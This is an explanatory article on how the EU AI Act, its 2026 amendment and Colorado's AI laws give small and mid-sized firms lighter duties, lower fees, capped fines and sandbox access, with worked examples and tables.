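# Small firms under AI law: exemptions, lighter duties and regulatory sandboxes

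## Who counts as small, and what forms relief takes

Laws on artificial intelligence often treat small firms more leniently than large ones. Depending on the country, a small developer may fill in a shorter form, pay a lower fee, face a smaller maximum fine or be exempt altogether. It may also be admitted to a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited programme in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. Defenders of this relief argue that complying with a rule costs a small firm about as much as a large one, so uniform rules favour companies that already have a legal department. Critics reply that a faulty system hurts people no matter who built it, and that exempting many firms could leave a serious gap in protection.

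The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 and applying in stages, contains detailed provisions to ease the burden on small firms. Its main product rules concern high-risk AI systems, meaning those with listed uses such as hiring or credit scoring and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", widened the relief for small firms. It also added a definition of small and medium-sized firms to the Act and created a second category for firms just above that size.

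### Providers and deployers

A start-up might sell software for ranking job applicants to a dental practice, which uses it to help choose a receptionist. Each has eight people. The start-up is the provider, because it develops the AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. US laws usually call the provider a "developer". The practice is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work.

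Hiring is a high-risk use, so both the start-up that makes the product and the dentists who use it have duties. The start-up must test and document the product and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before sale. For some systems, a notified body (an officially designated outside organisation) carries out the assessment; for others, the provider does it alone. The dentists mostly have to use the product as instructed and have a competent person oversee it.

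Exempting the practice takes one employer and a handful of applicants outside the rules, while exempting the start-up affects everyone who applies to any of its customers, some of which may be very large.

If the practice set up a general chatbot to score applicants, it could itself become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Act, the chatbot's original provider would then have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly said that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

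### The EU's size classes

The EU sorts firms by staff numbers, annual turnover and balance sheet total (roughly the value of everything a firm owns). The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation concerning the definition of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises* (2003) sets the ceilings for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and its *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) sets those for small mid-caps (SMCs).

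| Class | Staff | Turnover up to | Balance sheet up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | €2 million | €2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | €10 million | €10 million |
| Medium | fewer than 250 | €50 million | €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | €150 million | €129 million |

A firm must stay under the staff ceiling, but it needs to meet only one of the two financial ceilings, on turnover and balance sheet. An independent AI laboratory with 60 employees and €5 million in turnover is therefore an SME even if it has €1 billion in the bank. The phrase "SMEs, including start-ups", which appears throughout the Act, does not create a separate size class for start-ups.

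Headcount is measured in full-time work over a year, so part-timers count as fractions. Owner-managers count, but apprentices do not. A firm that crosses a ceiling changes class only if it stays on the new side for two consecutive accounting periods. Firms may declare their own status, subject to checks.

The rules on ownership stop a giant from passing off a subsidiary as a small business. If another company holds 25% or more of a firm's capital or votes without controlling it, the two are partner enterprises, and the firm must add that percentage of the partner's staff and finances to its own. If the other company holds a majority of the votes, or controls the firm in some other way, they are linked enterprises, and the firm must add everything:

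counted staff = own staff + (share held × partner's staff) + all staff of linked firms

Suppose the start-up has grown to 40 people and a technology company with 10,000 employees buys a stake in it. If the stake is 20%, the start-up still counts as having 40 employees. At 30% it counts as having 3,040, and at 60% it counts as having 10,040. The count jumps from 40 to 2,540 when the stake reaches 25%. An investor with a stake below 25% can still matter a great deal to the start-up, for instance as its supplier of computing power, but the investor's employees are not counted unless the contract amounts to control.

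A venture capital company may hold 25% or more of an SME without counting as its partner, provided that it does not control the firm. The European Commission's rule for small mid-caps is more lenient. An investment fund, its manager and the other companies it has invested in do not count as linked if they keep separate accounts and the fund has a plan to sell. As the rules are worded, a 40-person start-up controlled by a large fund might therefore fail the SME test, because it has to count the fund's other companies, but still qualify as a small mid-cap.

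The AI Act's new definitions cite only the passages of the two recommendations that set the ceilings, not the rules for counting groups, which are elsewhere in the same annexes. Those rules probably still apply, because the recitals of the amendment refer to the annexes as a whole and it would be odd to read the ceilings without the method for applying them. Other laws are more explicit. Prighter's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Recital 5* reproduces the wording of a law on the security of connected products, which applies the whole SME annex, including the rules on partner and linked firms.

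Almost every company in Europe falls into one of these classes. According to a tally at EUbusiness, there are 25.85 million companies, of which 24.2 million are micro-enterprises, about 1.39 million are small and about 211,000 are medium-sized. Of the 43,420 larger firms, around 38,000 have no more than 750 staff. Going by staff alone, relief that covers both SMEs and small mid-caps leaves about 5,400 companies, or roughly one in 5,000, subject to the full rules. These counts don't measure how much of the AI market those companies hold.

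The upper limit is also a political compromise. Officials created the small mid-cap class to soften what they call a "cliff-effect", the jump in paperwork when a firm outgrows SME status. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2025), a note from negotiations over several other laws, records that some governments wanted to extend the class to 1,000 staff and €450 million in turnover. Most of the others preferred 750 staff, and several worried that a much bigger class would weaken the position of real SMEs. They settled on fewer than 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or a €172 million balance sheet.

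The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), applies those higher ceilings to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and to several laws on trade, finance and products, but not to the AI Act. A company with 900 employees could therefore soon count as a small mid-cap under the GDPR while still being a large firm under the AI Act. Parliament adopted the package in late November 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), and the Council has yet to adopt it formally.

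### The forms of relief

- An exemption frees firms below a set size from a duty altogether.
- A scaled duty binds every firm, but smaller ones may meet it in a simpler way, for instance with a short official form for their technical documentation.
- Reduced fees cut the price of a step that the firm must still complete, such as a check by a notified body.
- Capped fines lower the cost of a breach. For most breaches of the AI Act, SMEs and small mid-caps face the lower of two maximums, a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover.
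- Later dates give firms more time to prepare.
- Guidance means advice, templates and training, and leaves the duty as it was.
- A sandbox gives a firm supervised testing, and in some countries a temporary waiver of certain rules.

Only an exemption frees a firm from a rule. Other kinds of relief lower the cost of complying or the penalty for a violation. In practice the difference can be small, since a simplified form that leaves out whatever an inspector would need is close to an exemption. The European Parliament and Council tried to guard against this in the rules on quality management systems, the written procedures by which a provider controls design, testing, data and responsibility. A provider may fit its procedures to its size, but must "in any event" keep the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. It is unclear how much simplification this allows, and the Commission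 has yet to issue guidelines that clarify it.

Some forms of relief are open only to certain classes of firm. SMEs and small mid-caps may both use the short documentation form, but a further simplification of the quality system is open only to SMEs with no partner or linked enterprises. An SME therefore loses it if an ordinary company holds a 26% stake, however small both firms are. Other relief helps small firms but applies to providers of every size. The same amendment postponed the main high-risk duties for all providers, to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

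### What each yardstick measures

Lawmakers decide who deserves lighter treatment based on staff numbers, revenue, user numbers, the computing power used to train a model, or how risky the AI's use is. A size threshold is the number of staff, users or computing operations at which a duty begins or changes.

| Yardstick | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | People whom the firm can spare for compliance | Reach: a few engineers can serve millions |
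| Revenue | Means to pay for compliance or a fine | Free products, and firms that live on investors' money |
| Users | How many people a fault can touch directly | How badly it hurts each, and people who never use the system themselves |
| Computing power | Very roughly, how capable a model is | Harmful uses of small models, and gains in efficiency |
| Risk of the use | How badly an error can hurt someone | How many people it affects, and whether the firm can afford the duty |

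The European Commission treats staff numbers as the main criterion and adds finances to capture a firm's real scale. It declined to rely on turnover alone because traders and distributors naturally have higher turnover than manufacturers. This approach suits software less well than most of the economy, because a software firm can multiply its customers without hiring anyone. A start-up and a dental practice with eight employees each are both micro-enterprises if their finances are modest, but the practice might screen thirty applicants in a year while the start-up's product might screen three million.

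Counting users would distinguish them only if the count included the people the system affects. The start-up's users are employers, perhaps a few hundred of them, but a biased ranking would hurt the applicants, who never log in.

The computing power used to train a model is one measure of size for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build products on. Regulators like it because a developer can know the figure before release, when the number of users is still unknown. But as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match last year's model above it. The measure is also close to useless for hiring software, because a very simple statistical model can discriminate as much as a large one.

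The risk of a system's use is the criterion closest to the purpose of safety law. Its weakness is that providers do much of the classification themselves. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk class, even though its use is listed. The provider must document that assessment and register the system, and authorities may ask to see the reasoning, but the firm that makes the initial decision also gains from it.

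Staff and revenue indicate how much regulation a firm can bear, while users, computing power and risk relate more to the harm it could cause. A threshold based on only one kind of measure will misjudge some firms on the other, and in AI probably quite a lot of them. Lawmakers can combine the two. Under the agreed change to the GDPR, an organisation with fewer than 1,000 employees may stop keeping records of its data processing, except for activities likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of people still requires records whatever the headcount. A combined test is harder to apply than a headcount because somebody has to assess the risk first, but it avoids excusing a firm from recording its most dangerous work just because it has few staff.

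### The two claims

The argument over small-firm relief comes down to two claims about cause and effect, and evidence could count against either.

The unsafe long tail is the idea that many small actors together cause much harm because rules or enforcement do not reach them. A testable version is that exempt firms cause more harm than they would if the law covered them. The extra harm is the number of exempt firms multiplied by the average amount of harm that coverage would prevent per firm, so with enough firms even a small amount could matter.

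To test the claim that exempting small firms leads to more harm, researchers can compare firms just below a size threshold with firms just above it, or follow the same firms as lawmakers grant or withdraw an exemption. Showing that small firms have worse safety records than large ones is not enough, because they might have worse records under any rules, for want of money or experience. The claim would be weakened if harm per person affected were about equal on both sides of the threshold, or did not change when the exemption did. An absence of reported incidents would prove little, because a firm that is exempt from reporting them will appear to have none. Where small firms have a scaled-down duty instead of an exemption, defenders of the claim must show that the simpler duty prevents less harm than the full one.

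Entrenchment occurs when rules strengthen large, established firms by burdening their smaller rivals more. It arises from fixed compliance costs, which are costs of obeying a rule that do not shrink with the size of the firm. It can be tested by examining whether uniform duties reduce the entry of new firms or raise concentration (the largest firms' share of the market), compared with what would have happened without those duties.

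Evidence would count against the entrenchment claim if it showed that start-ups under uniform rules entered a market and kept their share as well as start-ups in a similar market without the rules. Complaints about cost do not establish entrenchment, since a burden can be real and still too small to keep anyone out. Rising concentration after a law does not establish it either, because the price of computing power could push AI markets towards a few large companies without any regulation. Entry might also fall because the firms that stay away are the ones whose products could not meet a reasonable standard. That would confirm the claim as stated, but many people would consider it the intended effect of the rule.

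Both claims can be true of the same law. Evidence against uniform duties does not automatically favour a size threshold, because a threshold can also hold small firms back. If a firm with 249 employees puts off hiring the next one to keep its status, the relief has slowed the growth it was supposed to help. Researchers can test for this by checking whether firms bunch just under the ceiling.

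## What the EU AI Act asks of small firms

The AI Act does not exempt firms for being small. An eight-person start-up that sells hiring software has the same basic safety duties as a company with 10,000 employees. The concessions to small firms affect how they document those duties, what they pay for checks and advice, and how large a fine they risk. Critics who fear that exemptions leave unsafe systems unregulated therefore have to base their case in the EU on thin paperwork, low fines or weak enforcement.

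### Duties that apply at every size

The AI Act's definition of a provider has no size condition and includes firms that give their systems away, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. Article 16, which sets out the duties of providers of high-risk systems, has no size condition either.

For the start-up, this means a good deal of work before the first sale. It has to:

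- identify the risks of its ranking software and reduce them
- check the quality of its training and test data, including for bias
- write the technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- tell employers how accurate the product is and where it is likely to fail
- design the product so that a person can overrule it
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose

The provider then carries out the conformity assessment, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the system. After the sale, it must monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. It must also keep its documentation available for ten years. Many start-ups don't last that long, so each member state must decide how authorities can get the files if a provider goes bankrupt.

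Article 63 lets some SMEs simplify their quality management system, but under its second paragraph they must still meet every other requirement of the Act. That paragraph lists nine articles in particular, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and incident reporting.

Deployers get no size exemption either. The definition excludes only people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the dental practice is a deployer like any other employer. The Act also sets a lower maximum fine for SMEs that breach deployers' duties or the transparency rules, which would be pointless if SMEs were exempt.

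The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. They require, for example, that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, warned SMEs at the time that these rules had taken effect even though the high-risk rules had not. Providers of systems already on the market that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial.

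The prohibitions also apply to everyone. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, in December 2026.

A small laboratory that releases a general-purpose AI model is a provider too. The duties for such models took effect in August 2025, but providers whose models were already on sale have until August 2027 to comply.

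The EU AI Act does not cover systems built solely for scientific research. It also excludes development work before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. These exclusions may matter more to a small developer than any provision that mentions SMEs, but they apply equally to large companies.

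### Simpler paperwork

The best-known concession, in Article 11, lets SMEs and small mid-caps supply their technical documentation "in a simplified manner". Firms that choose this option must use a form that the Commission is required to design, and notified bodies must accept that form.

The form changes how firms present the information more than what they have to know. The documentation must still contain at least every element in the Act's standard list and demonstrate that the system complies. A start-up that never tested its software for bias will be unable to complete the relevant section, however short it is. The amount of work the form saves will depend on how much detail the Commission asks for under each heading.

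Only notified bodies have a duty to accept the form, which limits its value. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals to the amendment that biometric systems are currently the only listed high-risk uses that involve notified bodies. Notified bodies also check many regulated products, such as medical devices. The hiring start-up assesses its own product, so no notified body will see its form. However, an inspector from a national authority can require the start-up to demonstrate that its system complies. The inspector would presumably respect an official form, but the Act does not say that a completed form is enough to prove compliance.

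A second concession concerns the quality management system. Article 17 lists thirteen things the system must cover, including a compliance strategy, test procedures, data management and a record of who is responsible for what. The 2024 Act already let providers of every size fit these to their organisation, and the amendment only added that this applies "in particular" to SMEs and small mid-caps.

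Some of the thirteen items can be much simpler in a small firm. In a firm of eight, the record of responsibilities might take up half a page, and the procedure for answering regulators might only need to name one founder. Testing can't be reduced in the same way, because the number of tests depends on what the software does and whom it affects. The duty of rigour is the same for firms of every size, so a small firm can't cite its headcount as a reason to test less than the product requires.

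Article 63 goes further, letting independent SMEs meet "certain elements" of the quality system in a simplified way. Until July 2026, only micro-enterprises could do so. The European Parliament and Council said they raised the size limit to make compliance easier for "more innovators".

The Commission must decide in guidelines which elements qualify for simplification, and the simplification may not affect the level of protection. Together, these limits make it hard to say how much a firm can simplify. Little can be dropped if all thirteen items are necessary for protection, and if some are not, it is unclear why larger firms must carry them out in full. The most natural answer is that some formal procedures exist to coordinate large teams, and eight people in one room can manage without them. That argument is much weaker for a company with 200 employees, which can now use the same article.

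### Fees, advice and training

Article 62 contains most of the practical help. Member states must organise training suited to SMEs, run channels for their questions, help them take part in writing technical standards, and give them priority access to regulatory sandboxes. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, must supply templates and run an information website, but those are for firms of all sizes.

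The same article requires anyone setting the fee for a conformity assessment to take account of the needs of SME providers and reduce the fee in proportion to the firm's size, the size of its market and "other relevant indicators". It sets no percentage or ceiling. The European Commission's *Article 62*, a help page for businesses, summarises the rule as lower fees for SMEs, also without a figure. Two notified bodies could therefore offer very different discounts and both claim to have followed the rule. Article 62 of the Act also provides no money to replace the lost income, so a notified body that gives generous discounts may have to charge its larger customers more or take on fewer small ones.

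The hiring start-up gains nothing from this because it pays no outside assessor, but a start-up that makes diagnostic software for hospitals might save a lot of money.

Notified bodies must also avoid placing unnecessary burdens on providers. They must consider every provider's size, but take particular care with micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff. Medium-sized firms qualify for the SME discount but not for this extra care.

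Lawmakers softened one duty for all providers and deployers. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. They must now "take measures to support" that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The dental practice could probably comply by having the person who uses the hiring tool work through the provider's instructions and take a short course.

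The European Commission's 2025 proposal would have gone further, asking the Commission and the member states to foster AI literacy instead of firms. Parliament and the Council kept a duty on firms. In the recitals, they cite data indicating that the old version burdened smaller enterprises in particular, but they give no numbers. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching the literacy duty in Article 4, so for most firms any penalty depends on national law.

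Another change may help small firms but burden their suppliers. A start-up that builds a hiring product on another company's model can't document the model's weaknesses unless that company discloses them. The Act already required the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The amendment adds a fine for breaching that duty, which a start-up can cite when a much larger supplier doesn't respond to its requests. The duty also applies to small suppliers, except those that publish tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under an open-source licence.

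### Which relief reaches small mid-caps

As the table shows, the amendment extended some of the SME provisions to small mid-caps, left Article 62 as it was and limited Article 63 to SMEs. Some law-firm summaries report that it extended all the SME provisions, but the consolidated text doesn't support this.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation form (Art. 11) | Yes | Yes |
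| Quality system in proportion to size (Art. 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified elements of the quality system (Art. 63) | Only without partner or linked firms | No |
| Reduced fees for conformity assessment (Art. 62) | Yes | No |
| Tailored training and help with standards (Art. 62) | Yes | Not named, though some of it is open to all deployers |
| Priority in national sandboxes (Art. 62) | Yes | No |
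| Priority in a sandbox run by the AI Office (Art. 57) | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance from national authorities (Art. 70) | Yes | Yes |
| Regard for the firm's economic survival in penalties (Art. 99) | Yes | Yes |
| Lower of two maximum fines, prohibited practices (Art. 99) | Yes | No |
| Lower of two maximum fines, most other breaches (Art. 99) | Yes | Yes |
| Lower of two maximum fines, general-purpose models (Art. 101) | No | No |

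The confusion may come from earlier drafts. In one version of the recitals, the Council of the EU wrote that the measures for small-scale providers "should be extended to SMCs", with no qualification. The final version adds "where appropriate". The Commission may have added to the confusion with *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which lists planned guidelines on the parts of the quality system that "SMEs and SMCs" may simplify. Article 63 as enacted gives small mid-caps no such right. Guidelines addressed to both groups could still help small mid-caps, because they can rely on the general rule that a quality system should be proportionate to the provider's size, but a small mid-cap that followed the SME version exactly would be taking a legal risk.

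Under the extension, a company with 400 employees can therefore use a shorter form and faces a lower maximum fine for most breaches, but it still pays full price for an outside assessment.

### Fines

Article 99 sets each maximum fine using a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts and SMEs the lower. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds a paragraph 6a that gives small mid-caps the lower amount too, but only for the fines in paragraphs 4 and 5, not those in paragraph 3 for prohibited practices.

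The table applies these rules to an SME with a turnover of €2 million and a small mid-cap with one of €120 million. The last row comes from Article 101, which covers general-purpose models.

| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | SME, €2 million | Small mid-cap, €120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140,000 | €35 million |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €60,000 | €3.6 million |
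| False or incomplete information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20,000 | €1.2 million |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €15 million |

For the small mid-cap, 7% of turnover is €8.4 million. Its maximum fine for prohibited practices is still €35 million, or 29% of a year's turnover, because it doesn't get the lower figure for those breaches. It does for most others, which cuts its maximum from €15 million to €3.6 million.

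These are maximums, and actual fines may be far lower. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, the firm's size and market share, and whether the firm acted deliberately.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice still rises sharply when a firm outgrows the SME category. An SME with €50 million in turnover risks at most €3.5 million. If it grows into a small mid-cap, the maximum becomes €35 million, even if its turnover has barely changed. Lawmakers created the small mid-cap class to smooth out such jumps, but they left this one in place for the most serious breaches. They may have been unwilling to reduce penalties for conduct the EU has banned, although SMEs already had the lower maximum.

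Turnover is also a poor guide to what a young AI company can afford. For most breaches, the independent laboratory with €5 million in turnover and €1 billion in the bank faces a maximum fine of €150,000, or 0.015% of its cash. Read literally, the rule sets a maximum of zero for a start-up that had no turnover in the previous year. Authorities could still issue warnings, use other measures and take an unsafe system off the market, and losing the market probably worries a start-up more than a fine does. But the fine itself fails to deter well-funded companies with few sales so far.

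The special rule on fines for small firms does not cover providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives their maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended article contains no special rule for SMEs or small mid-caps. The rule in Article 99 applies only to the fines in "this Article". The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a firm with €2 million in turnover €15 million, but the Act does not rule it out.

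If the same laboratory trains a general-purpose model and sells its own chatbot based on it, the AI Office will usually supervise both. The maximum fine is €150,000 if the chatbot breaches the transparency rules and €15 million if the laboratory breaches its duties for the underlying model. There is a reasonable case for the higher maximum when a small company builds a powerful model, because the company can do harm far out of proportion to its size, but the same maximum applies to a tiny firm with a modest model.

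### The new dates and the missing forms

The postponed high-risk duties will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit by the relevant date, it can go on selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

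If the start-up launches its ranking software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to meet all of them. This favours firms already in the market, whatever their size, and is the amended Act's clearest example of a rule that could entrench incumbents. The advantage may not last, because software companies update their products often and a significant change ends it. The rule also gives providers a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make the product safer.

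Small firms are supposed to use the extra time to prepare, with the help of official forms and guidelines, but few of these are ready.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system | Published |
| Template for deployers' fundamental rights impact assessments | Draft, open for comments until 15 January 2027 |
| Guidelines on how the AI Act fits with EU product laws | Due by 1 August 2027 |
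| Guidance and voluntary template for monitoring after sale | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Simplified documentation form for SMEs and small mid-caps | No deadline; apparently not yet published |
| Guidelines on simplified quality systems for SMEs | No deadline; apparently not yet published |

Certain deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they start using it. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office has drafted a template for this assessment with the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and is looking for deployers of various sizes to test it on their own systems. The finished version will become an online tool, which deployers will have to use from 2 December 2027, and they will have to send the results to the national authority.

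Lawmakers set deadlines for two documents meant for providers of every size, but none for the two written for small firms. In the recitals, they ask the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time". If the documentation form appears in the autumn of 2027, a start-up will have had to prepare its documents without it, or wait for it and then rush. A large company is less exposed to this problem because it would not use the form.

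### The case for the changes and the objections

The main argument for the 2026 amendment is that the rules were due to apply before the tools for following them were ready. Technical standards were late, as were many national authorities. The European Parliament and Council concluded that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. The argument is strongest for small firms. Without a standard, a provider must decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate". A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to make a defensible guess, but a start-up might spend months on the wrong thing.

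The European Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates. Firms can now plan around known dates, but if the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless lawmakers intervene again.

The argument for including small mid-caps is weaker. In the recitals, lawmakers describe these companies as faster-growing, more innovative and more digitised than SMEs, and say that they face similar administrative burdens. Those strengths could equally be a reason to think they need less help. The recitals give no figures for the cost of compliance to a company of that size.

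Civil society groups opposed the changes from the start. In November 2025 European Digital Rights, a network of campaign organisations, and more than a hundred other groups called on the Commission to halt its wider package of digital reforms, which they saw as deregulation presented as simplification. They were concerned less about small firms than about the people AI systems affect. People wrongly rejected by a hiring or credit-scoring system must now wait sixteen months longer for protections the EU had already enacted, and companies will put many more such systems into use in the meantime.

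The EU's data protection authorities raised narrower objections in a joint opinion in January 2026. They supported simplification in principle but wanted firms to keep a duty to promote AI literacy. They also opposed a plan to end registration for systems in high-risk fields that their providers had judged to pose no significant risk. Without registration, outsiders would have struggled to find out which firms had made that judgment. Lawmakers partly accepted both objections. They kept the literacy duty in its softer form and still require providers to register these systems, though with fewer details.

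The objection about delay is hard to dismiss, because each month of postponement leaves job applicants without the Act's high-risk safeguards, whatever the provider's size. Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply, but they don't require a provider to test and document a hiring system before selling it. Supporters of the delay can reply that rules without standards or inspectors would have protected few people anyway, which is plausible for the first few months but less so for the full sixteen.

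The amended Act requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on how many companies have entered the market since the rules began to apply and how many of them are SMEs. These counts could give some evidence of whether the rules keep small firms out. By the first deadline, however, the high-risk rules will have applied to hiring software for only eight months and not at all to AI in regulated products, so the first count can show very little about their effect, and the next is not due until 2032.

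## Size exemptions and thresholds in other AI laws

The EU lightens duties for small firms without exempting them. Elsewhere, some legislatures have exempted firms below a certain size from particular duties, and others have written laws that apply only to the largest developers. Colorado enacted one size exemption and considered two much wider ones, but the law it adopted in 2026 has none.

### Colorado's exemption for small deployers

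The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using an AI system. Those with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could escape three of the more laborious duties:

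- running a risk management programme and reviewing it regularly
- assessing the system's impact every year, and again after any substantial change
- publishing a statement on their website about the systems they use and how they manage the risks

A small deployer still had to take reasonable care, tell people about the system before using it to make decisions about them, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and appeal. If it discovered that the system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

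The exemption also came with conditions. The deployer could not train the system on its own data, and could use it only in the ways the developer intended. It had to give consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied. The idea seems to have been that a dental practice, for example, could rely on the developer's work if it used the product exactly as sold. But if the developer supplied no assessment, the practice could apparently keep its exemption, and nobody would have assessed the system's impact.

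Another condition was that the system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. Read literally, this excluded any product that doesn't learn after sale, which was almost certainly unintended.

A deployer had to meet the conditions at all times, so a firm that hired its fiftieth full-time employee would have lost the exemption at once. EU firms, by contrast, change class only after two accounting periods. Losing the exemption had a limited effect, because a larger firm's risk programme only had to be reasonable for its size and complexity. The exemption had no rule for adding a parent company's staff to the headcount.

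Developers got no relief for being small. An eight-person start-up selling hiring software would have had all of a developer's duties, while its smaller customers would have been exempt from impact assessments.

### Two wider exemptions that failed

Colorado lawmakers tried twice in 2025 to widen the relief. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have raised the staff limit for deployers to 500 worldwide in 2027, then lowered it to 250 in April 2028 and 100 in April 2029. This would have given mid-sized firms extra time to prepare, while only smaller ones kept the exemption permanently. The bill would also have lifted more duties, including those to let people correct their data and appeal. A deployer that operated with other companies as a single business would have had to count all their staff if any company in the group supplied or paid for the system.

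A separate rule for hiring would have exempted deployers that used AI only to recruit outside candidates from all the deployer duties in the main section. The exemption would have covered deployers of any size until April 2030, and only those with fewer than 15 employees from then on. The dental practice would have qualified indefinitely, as long as it used the product as intended and passed on the developer's assessment.

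The bill's relief for developers used a better measure of potential harm than most. A developer could have skipped some documentation and a public statement if it had less than $10 million from outside investors, less than $5 million in annual revenue and less than five years in business. Its customers also had to have used its systems for no more than 10,000 consequential decisions in the previous year. The decision limit would have fallen to 5,000 and then 2,500 before the relief ended in 2030.

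A limit on the number of decisions includes those about job applicants, so a start-up whose product ranks three million applicants would far exceed it even with eight employees. But the developer would have to get the figures from its customers, because they make the decisions. A committee postponed the bill indefinitely on 5 May 2025, the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2025) reported.

The second attempt came in a special session that August. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) would have exempted any business with either fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue. A lender with 240 employees and $400 million in revenue would have been exempt, and so would a company with 2,000 employees and no revenue yet. The exemption would have covered the whole Act, including the duty of reasonable care, for both developers and deployers.

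Exempting a developer can also make compliance harder for its larger customers. The 2024 Act required developers to give deployers the documentation needed for impact assessments. If the bill had passed, a company with 5,000 employees that bought the start-up's hiring software would still have had to do the assessment, but the start-up would no longer have had to supply the documents. Large customers might then have preferred to buy from large suppliers, even though the exemption was meant to help small ones.

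The idea never got a full debate. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25B-1009* (2025), the sponsor, Representative Weinberg, asked the committee to postpone the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1009* (2025) gives the vote as 8–4. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that lawmakers ended the session by delaying the start of the 2024 Act from February to 30 June 2026.

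### The 2026 Act and the disputed exemption

In May 2026 Colorado replaced the 2024 Act with a narrower one. Commentators disagree about whether it exempts small firms. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) describes an exemption for organisations with 40 or fewer employees, but advises readers to check the enrolled bill, the final text sent to the governor. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, found no exemption for small deployers, and The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) also concludes that the exemption is gone.

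The enrolled version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no exemption based on number of employees or revenue. It defines a deployer as any "person doing business in Colorado" that deploys a covered system. Its exceptions depend on sector or use, such as insurance, medical devices and research.

Lawmakers instead cut the duties for everyone. They dropped the risk programme, the impact assessments and the website statement, which small deployers could already avoid, along with the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination, which small deployers could not. The main duties from January 2027 are:

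| Duty of a deployer | 2024 Act, 50 or more staff | 2024 Act, exempt small deployer | 2026 Act, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
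| Correction of data and human review | Yes | Yes | Yes, with review where commercially reasonable |
| Keeping records for three years | Yes, of impact assessments | No | Yes, to show compliance |

The new Act cuts larger deployers' duties to roughly the level that the old exemption set for small ones, and in some respects below it. The smallest firms gain less, and they must now keep records.

Developers of every size must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data went into it, what its known limits are and how to review its output. They must also announce important updates.

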